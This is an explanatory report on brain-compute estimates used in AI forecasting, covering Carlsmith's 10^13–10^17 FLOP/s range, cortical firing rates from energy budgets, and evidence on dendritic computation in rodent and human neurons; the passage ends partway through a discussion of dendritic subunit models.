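# How much computation inside neurons matters for brain-based forecasts of AI

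## The standard estimate of the brain's computing power and why forecasters use it

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence estimate how much computing power would be enough to do what a human brain does, then work out when computers, or the machines that train AI systems, will reach that scale. The usual estimate counts the signals that pass between nerve cells and treats each cell as a simple device that adds up the signals it receives. But nerve cells' branches also produce electrical events of their own, their connections contain intricate molecular machinery, and a few researchers have proposed that the cells exploit quantum effects. If this sub-neuronal computation (information processing by parts of a neuron) contributes much to what brains can do, the usual estimate is too low, and forecasts based on it may predict advanced AI too early.

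In this report, the standard estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 arithmetic operations per second, the range reached in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and consulted more than 30 experts. The two ends of the range differ by a factor of 10,000, so the estimate was uncertain even before anyone added computation by dendrites or molecules.

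### Neurons and FLOP/s

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving electrical and chemical signals. Signals from other neurons arrive mostly on the dendrites, which branch out from the cell body. A single long fibre, the axon, carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane maintain different concentrations of sodium, potassium and other ions inside and outside the cell, which produces a voltage across the membrane. Incoming signals raise or lower this voltage. Once it crosses a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions flow in, and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, runs down the axon.

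The end of the axon divides into terminals, each of which meets another cell at a synapse. A spike that arrives there can make the terminal release neurotransmitter, a chemical that crosses a narrow gap and opens channels in the receiving neuron, slightly shifting its voltage. Neuroscientists often summarise the expected size and direction of this shift as one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, and much of learning may consist of such changes. An average neuron has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. The basic unit of the standard estimate is the synaptic event, which is the arrival of one spike at one synapse.

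A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in a format like scientific notation, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a computer performs per second. In 2020, a V100, an Nvidia processor that cost about $10,000, could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, and the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10^17. A brain compute estimate is an estimate of how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the tasks a human brain performs, given the right software.

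Training a system can take far more computation than running it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites needs about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times more. A computer also needs enough memory, and fast enough links between memory and processor, to keep its arithmetic units from sitting idle. Carlsmith's figures assume that these other resources are adequate, so they don't show which actual machine would be sufficient.

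### Why forecasters compared computers with brains

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, believed that hardware was holding AI back. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI programs improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. His evidence came from tasks such as reading printed text, where good programs appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 million instructions per second, and programs that could learn new typefaces followed at 100 million. If hardware determines how fast AI improves, a forecaster who knows the brain's computing power can extend the trend in computer prices to estimate when AI will match the brain.

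Moravec got his conversion rate from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina sends signals for about a million image points roughly ten times a second, and in Moravec's account it detects edges and motion. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. Multiplying 100 by a million by ten gives 10^9 instructions per second for the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so he estimated its power at 10^14 instructions per second. He offered the chess computer Deep Blue as a check, since it had beaten Garry Kasparov with about a thirtieth of that power. The check works only if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, a fraction Moravec defended only as plausible.

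He expected machines this powerful to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. If one instruction counts as one FLOP, a single V100 had reached that computing power by 2020, but it cost ten times what he expected.

An estimate of 10^14 instructions per second for 100 billion neurons works out to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron. But he was estimating the computing power needed to run efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together, so extra complexity inside single neurons would not necessarily have raised his estimate.

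In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson questioned Moravec about the link between hardware and progress, including whose hardware was supposed to matter. Hanson pointed out that if it was the median researcher's computer, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. Moravec maintained that computer power was the limiting factor under the conditions of the time. He thought early AI researchers had gone wrong by trying to copy the conscious surface of thought, when most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second.

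The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil counted connections instead of scaling up a retina. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second (a hundred trillion connections, each making 200 calculations a second) and expected $1,000 of computing to match it within about twenty years. He called the software the more controversial part. Kurzweil (2005) gave two figures in the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. About 10^16 calculations per second would be enough to simulate what each brain region accomplishes. Also capturing the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection would take about 10^19 (10^11 neurons × 10^3 connections per neuron × 10^2 signals per second × 10^3 calculations per signal). The last factor is an early allowance for the complexity inside neurons, a round number that he does not derive in the appendix. He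 used the lower figure in his forecast.

The usual objection to all such forecasts is that a computer as powerful as a brain is useless without the right program. Machine learning bears on this objection because training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody knows how to write by hand. A system that needs more computation to run also generally needs more to train. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's at Open Philanthropy, therefore used estimates of the brain's computing power as one input to a model of when people could afford to train transformative AI systems.

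### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in four ways and put most weight on the method that starts from the brain's mechanisms and relies mainly on multiplication.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses in the brain | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Spikes arriving at each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Synaptic events per second | 10^13 | 10^15 |
| FLOP per synaptic event | 1 | 100 |
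| Total FLOP/s | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The low figure of 1 FLOP per event rests on a simple picture of the synapse. When a spike arrives, the receiving cell's voltage changes by the synaptic weight, which a computer can reproduce with one addition. Artificial neural networks also multiply each weight by the strength of the incoming signal, but a spike is all or nothing, so the multiplication is unnecessary. The addition doesn't need to be very precise. Published estimates put the precision of synaptic strengths and membrane voltages at a few bits, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit arithmetic would be adequate.

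Synaptic currents rise and fall over about 20 milliseconds instead of acting instantly, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that reproducing this time course takes 40 FLOP per event. Carlsmith rounded up to 100 FLOP for his high estimate to allow for things he might have missed, such as the randomness with which synaptic terminals release neurotransmitter.

Carlsmith's estimates for two other processes, learning and turning a neuron's inputs into spikes, fall within the same range. For spiking, he allowed 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron, depending on the detail of the neuron model, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s over 10^11 neurons. For learning, the models he considered mostly need no more than 100 FLOP per synaptic event. The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlsmith started with 1 FLOP per event, noticed that allowing up to 100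 would cover most of the complications he had read about, and acknowledged that his low and high values were neither principled nor fully independent.

The estimate depends as much on when synapses are counted as computing as on any biological fact. Carlsmith counted computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step, often once per millisecond. At that rate and one FLOP per update, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, and the low end of that range is the high end of the standard one. Carlsmith's choice is reasonable if nothing relevant happens at a synapse between spikes, because the extra updates are then wasted. It is harder to defend if synapses carry on some process of their own between spikes.

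### The firing rate

Several older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses per neuron, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal to get about 10^17 operations per second. That firing rate is almost certainly far too high as an average over the whole brain, although some neurons reach it for short periods. The best evidence against such a high average is the brain's energy supply.

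In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated how many spikes the human cortex's energy supply can sustain. He started from an analysis of rodent neurons in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) and scaled it up for human neurons, which have longer fibres and more synapses. By his calculation, a spike uses about 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, the chemical that cells use as fuel. Roughly half of that goes to reversing the ion flows that the spike sets off in the receiving neurons, and a third to propagating the spike along the axon.

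Lennie compared the energy each spike uses with the energy available to the cortex. Brain scans show how fast the cortex burns glucose, which is enough to produce 3.4 × 10^21 ATP molecules per minute. About half of this ATP powers the pumps that maintain the ion balance across cell membranes. The pumps use most of their share, 1.3 × 10^21 molecules per minute, to keep neurons and their supporting cells at their resting voltage, whether or not any neurons fire. That leaves 3.9 × 10^20 molecules per minute to reverse the ion flows caused by spikes. Divided among 1.9 × 10^10 cortical neurons, this is enough for an average of 0.16 spikes per second per neuron, or about one every six seconds.

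Lennie then adjusted several uncertain inputs at once so that spikes used less energy or more energy was available, and the average rose only to 0.94 spikes per second. Under his central assumptions, a rate of 1.8 spikes per second in the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 spikes per second would use more than the whole body does. At 100 spikes per second, consumption would be 79 times higher than normal. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* also concludes from this energy budget that cortical neurons seem unlikely to average much more than one spike per second.

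Electrode recordings usually suggest higher rates, but they tend to miss quiet neurons. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent. Carlsmith gave the energy argument most weight and settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. The argument's weakness is that Lennie's energy budget covers only the cortex, which on these figures holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons. Some cells elsewhere, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are known for being active. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted used averages of up to 10 spikes per second, which would add one order of magnitude to the top of his range.

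The correction is large enough to offset a lot of extra complexity. Kurzweil's more detailed simulation uses a thousand calculations for every signal. If it assumed 0.1 to 1 signals per second instead of 100, it would need between 10^16 and 10^17 calculations per second rather than 10^19, which is within the standard range.

### Enough computing power, and "equivalent" computing power

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. These estimates describe how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance, not how much the brain itself has. Carlsmith doubted that putting a number on the brain's own computing power has a clear meaning.

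He explained the difference with a bridge. Suppose someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river that already has a bridge, and wonders how many bricks to buy. If the existing bridge is brick, the builder can count its bricks, and if it is steel, the builder can try to work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel. Suppose the answer is 100,000. Then 100,000 bricks are enough, but the minimum might be far lower, because the old bridge is only one design and the builder can learn little from it about the best possible design. The question of how many bricks are "equivalent" to a steel bridge, however, has no definite answer until the person asking says what the equivalence is for.

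The FLOP/s "equivalent" to a brain could mean the least computing power that could perform the same tasks by any method, the least that could do so in a brainlike way, or the amount that the first human-built systems with that ability will use. These could differ by orders of magnitude. The second is also hard to pin down because nobody has a principled rule for how brainlike the method must be. Carlsmith looked only for amounts of computing power large enough to perform the tasks, and it is generally easier to show that some amount is enough than to show that nothing smaller would be.

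He did give probabilities for the minimum FLOP/s for one kind of brainlike model, which has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse, each with roughly the same role as its biological counterpart.

| FLOP/s needed for such a model | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10^13 | about 15% |
| 10^13 to 10^15 | about 30% |
| 10^15 to 10^17 | about 30% |
| 10^17 to 10^21 | about 20% |
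| Above 10^21 | about 5% |

Even the standard estimate leaves a one-in-four chance that a model of this kind would need more than 10^17. The main reasons included complexity in dendrites and in the mechanisms of learning, and the possibility that synapses need updating at every time step. These numbers are rough and subjective, as the estimate itself states.

### The signalling premise

Carlsmith leaves most of a cell's biology out of the sum on the premise that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's performance only if it affects the signals the cell sends to other cells. He first encountered this idea through Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. On this premise, a model that responds to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing signals as a real neuron can stand in for it, whatever the model leaves out. Replacing every relevant cell with such a model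 would produce a system that performs as the brain does.

The premise is hard to dispute if "signals" covers everything one cell does to another, including the slower chemical messages that spread through tissue and the currents that pass directly between touching cells. It means a model can skip much of what a neuron does, such as repairing its membrane and making proteins, except where that work alters what the neuron sends. The model still has to reproduce slow processes that affect later signals, such as a molecular change that adjusts a synaptic weight today and alters signals tomorrow.

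But the premise doesn't limit how much computation goes into determining the signals. A neuron could take in a modest stream of spikes, perform a very complex computation on them, and send out a single spike. The model would need to produce that spike at the right moment, and there might be no way to do so with little computation.

Some of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that the small amount of information passing in and out of a neuron suggests a simple relation between its inputs and outputs. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, each receiving one spike a second at a precision of one millisecond, a neuron takes in perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 bits a second, and it puts out far fewer. Carlsmith replied that a computation can be very long even when its input and output are short. For example, factoring RSA-240, an 800-bit product of two primes, took roughly 900 years of processor time. He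 thought the experts' argument might well be sound, but no one had given him a version that derived a limit on FLOP/s from the number of bits going in and out.

Without such a limit, much depends on where a researcher places the burden of proof. Some neuroscientists start with a simple neuron model that has had some success and ask for strong evidence before adding to it, while others start with the cell's full biophysical detail and ask for strong evidence before removing any. Experiments have not settled this, because nobody can record all the inputs to a neuron's dendrites in a living animal, or stimulate them all to see how the cell responds. Carlsmith leaned towards the simple models and set aside quantum effects and microtubules (protein filaments inside the cell). He thought computation in the dendrites was probably the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation is needed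 to turn a neuron's inputs into spikes.

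## Electrical signals in dendrites and what they compute

Most of the evidence about dendrites comes from pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. A pyramidal neuron has short basal dendrites around its cell body and one thick apical dendrite that extends towards the surface of the brain. The apical dendrite has side branches along its length and divides at the top into thin branches called the tuft. The simplest model of the cell, a point neuron, leaves out this shape and adds up all the inputs at one place. That works if each input adds a fixed amount to the total, but in real dendrites the effect of an input often depends on other inputs arriving nearby.

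### How a dendrite combines its inputs

If a dendrite were only a leaky cable, a voltage change at a synapse would shrink on its way to the cell body as current leaked out through the membrane. Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020), in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*, measured this loss in living slices of cortex removed during surgery for epilepsy or tumours. They placed one electrode on the dendrite and another on the cell body of neurons in layers 2 and 3. A steady voltage change fell to about 37% of its starting value over each 0.195 mm. The cell bodies lay about 0.85 mm below the brain's surface on average, and at that rate only about 1% of a voltage change would remain after travelling that distance.

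Signal loss with distance doesn't by itself rule out a point neuron, because a modeller can give distant synapses smaller weights. Interactions between synapses are harder to represent with weights alone. The higher the local voltage already is, the less current flows in through an open synapse, so many synapses that open together on one thin branch reduce each other's current more than they would if spread over the whole tree. Li, Sun and Zang (2026), in *Neuronal XOR computation requires temporally activated synaptic information*, simulated human layer 2/3 neurons whose synapses had only AMPA receptors, the fast receptors at excitatory synapses. The combined response was always smaller than the sum of the separate responses.

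NMDA receptors can reverse this effect. They sit at many of the same synapses, but at the neuron's resting voltage magnesium ions block their channels, so little current flows even when the neurotransmitter glutamate is present. A rise in voltage drives the magnesium out. Current then flows in, raises the voltage further and unblocks more channels. In the equation that Li and colleagues used, about 1% of the maximum NMDA current can flow at −75 millivolts, 14% at −40 and 43% at −20 (leaving aside the direct effect of voltage on the current). The NMDA current also decays over about 35 milliseconds in their model, compared with 2 milliseconds for the AMPA current, so inputs have longer to build on one another.

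Twenty inputs scattered over the dendritic tree may each raise the voltage slightly and leave nearly all the NMDA channels plugged, but the same twenty on one branch can raise the local voltage enough to trigger an NMDA spike. An NMDA spike is one kind of dendritic spike, a self-amplifying electrical event that starts in a dendrite rather than the cell body.

*Geometrical determinant of nonlinear synaptic integration in human cortical pyramidal neurons* (Yoon, 2024) tested this in 172 layer 2/3 cells from 22 patients. A laser released glutamate at chosen spines, the small knobs on dendrites that carry most excitatory synapses, first one at a time and then at up to 35 together. Once enough spines on one branch were active, the voltage at the cell body exceeded the sum of the separate responses, and calcium flowed into the branch. This happened in basal dendrites, side branches and the tuft.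 But 35 active spines on a single far branch of the tuft were often too few to make the neuron fire, so a branch can amplify its inputs without determining the neuron's output. The simulations by Li and colleagues don't fully match these experiments. With both receptor types present, they produced strong amplification when inputs were staggered in time, but little when all the synapses were active at once.

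Dendrites also contain sodium and calcium channels that open when the voltage rises, whether or not glutamate is present. Sodium channels produce dendritic spikes that last a few milliseconds. Calcium channels can sustain a spike for tens of milliseconds in the thick apical dendrites of layer 5 neurons, whose cell bodies lie deeper in the cortex.

### Spikes that travel back from the cell body

When a neuron fires, the spike runs down the axon and also back up into the dendrites, weakening as it goes. In the human cells that Gidon and colleagues recorded, the spike shrank to 37% of its size with every 0.29 mm it traveled. These back-propagating spikes let calcium into the dendrites, which helps determine whether synapses there strengthen or weaken.

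A series of spikes in the cell body can set off a calcium spike in the apical dendrite if it is fast enough. In *Widespread and Highly Correlated Somato-dendritic Activity in Cortical Layer 5 Neurons* (2019), Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues made cell bodies in slices of mouse visual cortex fire ten spikes at different rates. The series had this effect at 200 spikes per second but not at 50. Triggering a calcium spike by injecting current into the dendrite also made the cell body fire rapidly.

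An earlier experiment showed that bursts depend on this loop. In *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*, Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) used an electrode to control the voltage of rat apical dendrites and stop them from producing their own spikes. Current injected at the cell body still made the neurons fire, but the bursts disappeared. Whether a rat layer 5 neuron sends one spike or a burst therefore depends partly on the state of a dendrite several tenths of a millimetre away.

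The dendrite's response also depends on the neuron's recent firing. In *Voltage dynamics of cortical dendrites in vivo*, Wong-Campos, Park and colleagues (2026) used light to make layer 2/3 neurons in living mice fire steadily. Compared with later spikes in the series, the first back-propagating spike was about half as large in the far dendrites, and spikes 50 to 100 milliseconds after the start were about 13% larger. So the far dendrites responded more strongly to an increase in the firing rate than to isolated spikes or long steady trains.

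### Exclusive-or in a single dendrite

The best-known claim about computation in a human dendrite also comes from Gidon and colleagues. When they injected steady current into apical dendrites, the dendrites fired calcium spikes, and in 27 of 39 cells they fired repeatedly. A toxin that blocks sodium channels did not stop the spikes, but blocking calcium channels with cadmium did. Unlike ordinary all-or-nothing spikes, these were largest when the current was just strong enough to trigger them and shrank as it increased. On average, a current 39% above the threshold reduced them to a little over a third of their maximum size.

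In one neuron, dendritic currents of 260 and 275 picoamperes made the cell body fire, while weaker and stronger currents did not. But only 4 of the 12 cells that could be compared this way fired less as the dendritic current grew. In 20 of 37 cells, the dendritic spikes did not make the cell body fire.

A response that peaks at moderate input could let a dendrite compute exclusive-or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

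| Input X | Input Y | AND | OR | Exclusive-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A point neuron that fires when its weighted input exceeds a threshold can compute AND or OR, but it cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose the weights are *a* and *b* and the threshold is *t*. The neuron must stay silent when both inputs are 0, so *t* cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so *a* and *b* must each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* also exceeds *t*, so the neuron fires when both inputs arrive, when it should stay silent. The first artificial neural networks had the same limitation, as the 2024 review *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts, and overcoming it required extra layers.

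Gidon and colleagues showed how a dendrite could compute exclusive-or, using a compartmental model, a simulation that divides a neuron into many small pieces, each with its own voltage. They gave a stretch of apical dendrite two groups of 25 excitatory synapses. Either group alone triggered a large calcium spike, but both together produced a much smaller one. Adding 20 inhibitory synapses restored the large spike. They observed the unusual response to injected current in real cells, but demonstrated the exclusive-or only in the simulation.

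Some reviews put the result more strongly. According to *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* (2025), these calcium spikes give human layer 2/3 neurons abilities that rat neurons lack, similar to those of a multi-layer network. In their commentary *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, Fişek and Häusser (2020) write more cautiously that a simplified model shows such dendrites can compute exclusive-or "in principle".

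That caution still seems right. Yoon looked for the effect using glutamate at synapses in the tuft instead of current from an electrode, and did not find it. Yoon could have missed it, though, by recording voltage at the cell body, where a calcium spike confined to the dendrite might barely register. Li and colleagues got exclusive-or at the cell body in their simulations, but only when the inputs arrived at scattered times, not when all the synapses in a group were active at the same instant. They also took their model's calcium spike from Gidon and colleagues, so their simulations test whether the mechanism would be robust, not whether real synapses trigger it. In the basic demonstration, each active synapse received about 20 spikes a second, far above the cortical average of roughly one or fewer, although more synapses could partly make up for lower rates.

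Even if human dendrites do compute exclusive-or, it is a small computation that two point neurons feeding a third can do. A single point neuron would then be too simple a model of the cell, but the FLOP/s a better model requires would depend on how many such nonlinear parts it needs.

### Human and rodent dendrites

Human pyramidal neurons are larger than those of rats and mice, and in layer 5 the extra length leaves the far dendrites more electrically isolated from the cell body. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2018) compared temporal lobe slices from neurosurgical patients with slices from a similar region in rats. A steady voltage halved over about 0.45 mm in both species, but human dendrites are much longer, and one recording site was 1.8 mm from the cell body. In one rat neuron, a dendritic spike that started 0.54 mm from the cell body came with a burst, while in one human neuron a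 spike that started 1.26 mm away died out before reaching the cell body. Human dendritic spikes were also briefer, and few human cells fired the fast bursts seen in most rat cells.

The researchers stopped the cell body from firing in six rat neurons to test whether human dendritic spikes are briefer because of different ion channels or just weaker coupling between dendrite and cell body. The rat dendritic spikes became as brief as the human ones, which points to weaker coupling.

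Researchers disagree about how isolation affects computation. Fişek and Häusser suggest that it could make far dendrites more independent and give the neuron a wider range of computations. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues emphasise that the far dendrites of human cells have limited influence on when the cell fires. If only effects on a cell's outgoing signals matter, independence adds useful computation only if the results eventually affect those signals, either directly or by changing how the neuron learns. A dendritic spike that dies out could still alter nearby synapses, but its immediate effect on firing is small.

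In layer 2/3, by contrast, Gidon and colleagues found that human dendrites were more excitable than rodent ones, which fire at most one dendritic spike in response to a similar steady current. An earlier study that Yoon discusses found NMDA spikes in fewer than 30% of human layer 2/3 cells but more than 70% of mouse cells. Yoon, who could place inputs more precisely, concluded that all human layer 2/3 dendrites can amplify clustered inputs. At least some of the apparent difference between species may therefore come from how the cells were stimulated.

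Another possible cause is the tissue itself. Yoon found that neurons from epilepsy patients were less excitable and had a higher threshold for amplification than neurons from tumour patients, although clinicians had judged both kinds of tissue to be healthy. Researchers cannot easily get the same tissue from healthy people.

Humans may also be unusual among mammals more generally. *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 paper, summarises a comparison of layer 5 neurons in ten mammalian species, which found that all except humans keep the same total ion-channel capacity per unit volume of cortex. The human value is about a quarter of what the pattern in the other nine predicts, according to *One Disorder, Two Brains*, a review from November 2026. This is a reason not to estimate what human dendrites do by scaling up rodent ones, though fewer channels don't imply less computation.

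### Dendrites in living animals

Experiments on brain slices can show what a dendrite is able to do when an experimenter supplies the input, but not how often the brain supplies such input. In 1999, *In vivo dendritic calcium dynamics in deep-layer cortical pyramidal neurons* reported calcium spikes in the apical dendrites of living rats during whisker stimulation. Since then, researchers have mostly disputed how often dendrites act separately from the cell body and from each other.

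*Dynamics of cortical dendritic membrane potential and spikes in freely behaving rats* (Moore, Ravassard and colleagues, 2017) reports the most dramatic numbers. The researchers implanted bundles of four fine wires in the cortex of nine rats. Such wires normally pick up faint spikes from nearby cell bodies. On 25 occasions, the signal became much larger overnight, with broad spikes, and resembled a recording from inside a dendrite. They concluded that the brain's supporting cells had sealed a piece of dendrite against the wires. During deep sleep, these presumed dendrites fired about 7 times a second, compared with 1.6 for cell bodies. While the rats moved around, the presumed dendrites fired 12.8 times a second, compared with 2 for the cell bodies of pyramidal neurons. The paper's summary describes the dendritic rate during exploration as tenfold higher, but these medians give a factor of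 about six.

If these rates are typical, most dendritic spikes never make the cell body fire. But Moore and colleagues compared each dendrite with the cell bodies of other neurons, because they couldn't record a dendrite and its own cell body together. They also had to infer that the signals came from dendrites, using spike shapes, electrical tests of the wires and simulations. The inference is plausible, but it relies on a kind of recording that worked on only 2% of recording days.

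Imaging the dendrite and cell body of the same neuron has given a very different result. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues (2019) used a fluorescent calcium sensor in the visual cortex of five awake mice to follow 156 pairs, each a layer 5 cell body and its apical trunk about 0.36 mm away. Weighted by size and duration, about 97% of the calcium activity in one place coincided with activity in the other, so the dendrites were rarely active alone. Showing the mice films or letting them run increased the activity but did not reduce this overlap. The researchers took this as evidence that dendritic spikes are a routine part of cortical computation, since the slice experiments had shown that ordinary slow firing doesn't produce the dendritic signal.

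Francioni, Padamsey and Rochefort (2019), in *High and asymmetric somato-dendritic coupling of V1 layer 5 neurons*, followed the signals further up, into 70 tuft branches of 14 neurons. Fewer than 3% of calcium events appeared in one branch and not in another. Many of those were so small that the other branch may have had the same event just below the detection threshold. Almost all events in the tuft also appeared at the cell body, but about 40% of the cell body's events faded before they reached the far tuft. The paper also cites a study of mouse motor cortex that found separate calcium signals in individual branches, linked to particular movements.

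Calcium sensors are slow and can miss brief sodium spikes like those Moore and colleagues reported, so agreement in calcium signals doesn't rule out fast independent events. Wong-Campos and colleagues addressed this by imaging voltage directly, in the cell body and several apical branches of the same layer 2/3 neuron. In nine awake mice, they found 3.25 brief spikes a minute that were confined to one branch, and 77 back-propagating spikes a minute. None of the local spikes triggered a spike at the cell body. Moore and colleagues had recorded roughly 770 spikes a minute in the dendrites of moving rats, and believed that most of them were local. That total is more than 200 times the rate of local spikes in the mice. Differences in species, brain region and behaviour might explain part of the gap, but the voltage imaging has the advantage of showing the cell body and dendrites of the same neuron.

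Slower voltage changes were also largely shared between branches. For branches more than 0.3 mm apart, the correlation was 0.73 under anaesthesia and 0.50 in awake mice. Noise in the recordings would have limited these correlations to about 0.94 and 0.85, respectively, even if the branches' voltages had been identical. But light aimed at one branch mainly changed the voltage in that branch. This suggests that the branches' voltages changed together mostly because the branches received similar inputs, not because of the cell's wiring. If so, the voltages might differ more when the inputs do, as could happen during a demanding task.

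Some findings point that way. Voigts and Harnett (2020) reported that cell bodies and dendrites in a brain region involved in navigation encode space differently when mice move freely in two dimensions. Harnett also led the 2019 study that found tight coupling between the two in mice with their heads held still. Wong-Campos and colleagues mention another study in which dreaming (REM) sleep uncoupled calcium activity in layer 2/3 apical dendrites from the cell body. Branches with nearly the same voltage can have quite different calcium signals, though, because calcium channels respond steeply to small changes in voltage and calcium spreads about 100,000 times more slowly than voltage. These calcium differences could matter for learning even when they have little effect on the next spike.

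It is well established that dendrites are nonlinear in both rodents and human tissue, but it is uncertain how many branches act independently during behaviour. In quietly awake mice, the apical dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons behave largely as one electrical unit, while the rat recordings and the navigation study are compatible with much more independence in freely moving animals. There is no comparable evidence for humans. When Fişek and Häusser wrote in 2020, nobody had recorded from dendrites in a living human brain, and they expected practical and ethical obstacles to doing so.

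## The cost of dendrites in simple neuron models

A dendrite that amplifies some combinations of inputs and suppresses others makes a neuron more capable than a point neuron, but modeling that neuron does not necessarily take much more computation. The extra computation depends mainly on how many separate parts a model of the dendrites needs and how often a computer must recalculate each part.

### Four neuron models and their costs

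Carlsmith took several models of how a neuron turns its inputs into spikes and calculated how much computation each would need to simulate 10^11 neurons. These figures exclude the computation needed to add up synaptic events, which he counted separately.

| Neuron model | Cost for one neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10^13 |
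| Izhikevich model | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10^15 |
| Single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10^17 |
| Detailed compartmental model | perhaps 10^10 FLOP every millisecond | perhaps 10^24 |

The threshold unit comes from artificial neural networks. It outputs zero when its total input is negative and the total otherwise. Eugene Izhikevich's model has two equations with a single squared term, and it reproduces some behaviour that simpler models miss, such as firing that slows down during a steady input. The Hodgkin-Huxley model describes the ion channels that produce a spike. It takes more computation because its equations contain exponentials, which Izhikevich counted as ten operations each, and because it runs in shorter time steps.

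None of these three models has dendrites. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about 100 times as much computation as the Izhikevich model and adds detail about ion channels, but it still represents the neuron with a single voltage. Only the compartmental model represents the cell's shape.

The figure of 10^24 for that model is very rough, because nobody counted the operations. Carlsmith started from an artificial neural network that other researchers had trained to imitate a detailed simulation of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron. The network needs about 10^7 FLOP for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, and an early version of the researchers' paper reported that it ran about 2,000 times faster than the simulation. Carlsmith multiplied the network's FLOP by 1,000 to estimate that the simulation needs 10^10 FLOP per millisecond. But running time is a poor guide to the number of operations, since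 it also depends on the hardware and on how well the software uses it. Eve Marder, a neuroscientist, told Open Philanthropy that the computation needed for even a Hodgkin-Huxley model varies a lot with the platform, the programming language, the method of integration and the time step.

Another way of estimating the compute gives a much lower figure. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists Carlsmith consulted, had a hunch that a model would have to divide a neuron into hundreds or perhaps thousands of compartments, each about 0.01 mm long. If each of 1,000 compartments takes as much compute as a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron, the whole brain needs about 10^20 FLOP/s. Extra types of ion channel and shorter time steps would raise this, but they would have to raise it by a factor of 10,000 to reach 10^24.

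The choice of time step can change which model needs less computation. The simplest spiking models, called integrate-and-fire models, add up inputs and fire when the total reaches a threshold, which can take as little as 5 FLOP per step. Hansel and colleagues (1998) found that standard methods needed steps of 0.001 milliseconds to reproduce how large networks of these neurons synchronise. At that rate, the simple model would need 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, more than the Hodgkin-Huxley figure in the table. But Chris Eliasmith, who builds large brain simulations, typically uses steps of one millisecond, and his simulated neurons can recognise digits and predict sequences of them.

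### Dendrites as a small network

Some models are more detailed than a point neuron but simpler than a full compartmental simulation. They divide the dendritic tree into subunits, each representing a branch or group of branches. Each subunit sums its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the total. The cell body then sums the subunits' outputs and applies its own nonlinear function.

If a subunit's output stays low for small total input and then rises steeply, it roughly imitates how NMDA spikes amplify clustered inputs. The model is a small two-layer neural network, except that each input reaches only one subunit.

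Carlsmith lists two tests of how well such models work. In one, Poirazi and colleagues (2003) gave a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron widely varied patterns of input, spread unevenly over its dendrites. A two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the simulated neuron's responses, while a single-layer network, in effect a point neuron, explained 82%. The point neuron therefore accounted for most of the variance, and adding subunits accounted for two-thirds of the rest.

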